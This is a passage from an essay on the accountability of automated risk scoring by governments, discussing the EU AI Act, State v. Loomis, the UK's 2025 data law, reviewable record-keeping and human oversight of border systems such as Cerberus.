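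The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as borders, benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little use before those dates. Suppliers and public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. The deadline is the end of 2030 for AI in the EU's own large migration databases if it enters service before August 2027.

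The Act will never cover some harmful systems, because its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people. An EU country could probably copy Robodebt's income averaging, or HMRC's search for missing return flights, without meeting any of these requirements.

### Warnings without reasons

*State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin supreme court's ruling on COMPAS scores, was almost the reverse of the Austrian case. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether the score was accurate, because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

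The court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Besides the warning about minority offenders, the court required written warnings that the company has kept the weighting of factors secret, that the scores are based on group data and can't identify a particular high-risk individual, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

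Judges learn about uncertainty from these warnings, which is unusual. The Austrian customer has a right to learn why she received her score, but not how reliable it is. Defendants after Loomis learn that scores in general may be unreliable, but not how the tool arrived at their own. The traveller would need both kinds of information about her own case.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The company that made it had offered to submit a brief, but the court turned it down. In Bovens's terms, the forum had the power to ask questions, but the actor who could have answered them wasn't there. Kentucky's recent face recognition ruling is more promising because it lets a man question the detective who allegedly left the doubts about a match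 out of the warrant application.

### The British change of 2025

The UK kept the EU's rule on automated decisions after Brexit, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the change taking effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without human involvement, which they could previously do only in a few situations. Strict limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

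These protections apply only if no human being was meaningfully involved in the decision. When an organisation judges whether anyone was, it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. HMRC says that its staff made each decision to suspend child benefit. A parent who wanted to use such protections in a similar case would first have to show that the staff's involvement wasn't meaningful, perhaps by proving that they approved nearly every match, which would require HMRC's own records. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments, but they don't have to follow them.

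The Act doesn't require an organisation to disclose a score's error rate or how close the score was to the threshold. A person can ask for a human to review the decision, but the reviewer may see only the same two-word label.

### What the traveller's file would need

Cobbe and colleagues propose that agencies build "reviewable" systems, in which people can later reconstruct the whole process and not only the model. They take the idea from English administrative law. A judge reviewing a minister's decision normally asks whether the minister considered everything relevant, ignored what was irrelevant and took the decision personally, rather than whether the decision was right. The judge can do this without knowing what the minister was thinking, and could review the use of a classifier in the same way without understanding its weights.

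Their framework has four stages, each with its own records:

1. **Commissioning:** why the agency wanted the system, what it bought and from whom, and what risks it expected.
2. **Model building:** where the data and labels came from, which choices the engineers made, and how they tested the result.
3. **Decision-making:** the inputs and outputs in each case, the version of the system, what the official saw, what the official did and what happened next.
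4. **Investigation:** who audited the system, what they found, and what the agency disclosed to whom.

The third stage matters most for an individual complaint. Cobbe and colleagues insist that an agency should record what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual. For example, a time stamp can show that a review lasted nine seconds, even if the manual calls for a careful individual review.

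The most common reason such records don't exist is that officials and engineers don't realise anyone will need them, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. Companies, by contrast, may hide information deliberately to protect a product. The term fits the border agency well, since the file has no field for the 0.62 and nobody there decided to conceal it.

With a few more fields, the traveller could make a case:

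| What the file contains | What she could argue |
|---|---|
| The score, 0.62, and the threshold, 0.60 | She was barely above the line, so "high risk" misdescribes her |
| The reason for the threshold | The agency chose 0.60 partly with extra questions in mind, and used it to refuse her |
| Error rates for similar cases | Of visitors with her score, 38 in 100 leave on time, and only eight earlier visitors took her route |
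| The model version and the results of retraining | Four of ten equally accurate models clear her |
| What the officer saw, and for how long | The officer read her form but never saw her employer's letter |

The record wouldn't guarantee that she wins. Many tribunals ask whether something is more likely than not, and the agency could reply that a calibrated 0.62 meets that standard. The error rates for similar cases therefore matter. If only 35 of every 100 visitors on her route overstay, as in the earlier example, the agency's own evidence favours her. If the agency has too few files to calculate that rate, she can argue that it treated an average for other people as a finding about her, and that the officer ignored a relevant fact.

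The challenge in the last row may be the easiest to win, because a tribunal can understand that an officer didn't read a letter even if it has never heard of calibration.

The British Home Office's new watch-list system, Helios, searches separate lists held by the police, the security services and others instead of one central list. If two agencies want different things done about the same person, an automatic ranking usually decides which instruction takes priority. Designers told Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche that Helios had no audit trail at the time of the interviews. Without one, someone stopped because of an entry might have great difficulty finding out which agency made it, let alone how sure that agency had been.

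### Whether openness helps smugglers

Security agencies object that people with something to hide would use this information to avoid detection. The objection is strongest against publishing criteria, because a smuggler who learns that a particular travel agent and route trigger a match will book elsewhere. It is weaker against telling a refused traveller how often the system is wrong, because an error rate doesn't reveal what to change.

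Scores fall between the two. A smuggler who sends several people with slightly different bookings learns something from a plain flag only when the result changes, but exact scores would show the effect of each difference in the bookings. An agency could reduce this risk by disclosing scores only to people it has already refused, or by rounding them, as long as the rounded score still shows which side of the threshold the person was on. In sensitive cases, it could give the full record only to a judge. The CJEU accepted a similar compromise when it let authorities withhold criteria at first, but not from the court.

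Even when a judge can see the criteria, keeping them secret from the person puts her at a disadvantage, because the judge may not notice that a detail has an innocent explanation.

A few hundred characters of text for each of ten million travellers would fit on a phone. The extra work for reviewers is a larger burden, but it still seems modest. At the EU's 2019 rate of 5,900 matches per million passengers, an extra minute of writing for each match would take about 98 hours, or roughly two and a half weeks of one person's work, for every million passengers whose bookings the system examines.

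Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed logs of decisions about people can harm those people's privacy if the logs leak, and may attract the interest of police and intelligence services. Too much information can also make a system harder to examine, because an agency can hide the one relevant page among thousands of others. They therefore recommend recording only what whoever is likely to review the decisions would need. An agency could also delete a label such as "high risk" when it deletes the log, so that the label never outlasts the evidence for it.

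### Oversight as a seal of approval

Amoore's objection goes further because it applies even if every official follows the rules. She argues that an algorithmic decision has no identifiable person as its author because it emerges from designers, officers, training data and a model together. Requiring a human to approve the output then supplies an author after the fact, so the public sees a person in charge and the system can expand.

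In Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche's interviews about the British border system Cerberus, its designers said repeatedly that a human would always decide. One spoke of giving the machine's conclusion "a human seal of approval" that it was fair. Yet the screen doesn't show officers how the analysis reached its result, to avoid overloading them. Another interviewee said of the division of labour, "We're doing the thinking at this end". The officers' decisions also label data for future models, so a hurried approval could teach the next model that the flag was right.

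Checks for discrimination were also weak. A model can infer religion or ethnicity from a route or a postcode, even after the Home Office removes sensitive details from bookings, such as a request for a halal meal. The department's designers nonetheless regard the search for unusual travel as neutral. An interviewee said the team would audit the data for bias later, because it was still building the foundations. Members of the department's ethics group said the Home Office had set aside their draft principles for AI. The Home Office maintained that Cerberus fell within its existing powers and treated protected groups even-handedly.

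These interviews show how the designers understood oversight, but they don't measure how often officers reject a lead. They do show that an agency can satisfy a rule requiring "a human in the loop" even when nobody has a new reason for doubt.

The objection is weaker against accountability in Bovens's sense, which doesn't need a single author. A tribunal can ask the engineers about the eight files, the managers about the threshold and the officer about the letter, and hold each responsible for their part. Amoore herself favours such partial accounts. An organisation can usually also answer for the whole. When Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche asked about the private companies involved in Cerberus, a Home Office interviewee said that the liability, ownership and intellectual property were "all ours".

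Whether a duty of oversight restores any doubt depends largely on what happens when someone neglects it. If a border agency loses a traveller's score and the tribunal still upholds the decision to refuse her entry, keeping the score is optional in practice. A tribunal could instead give the words "high risk" no weight unless the agency produces the score, the threshold and the evidence the officer saw. Without them, the agency would have to justify the refusal on other grounds or let her in.
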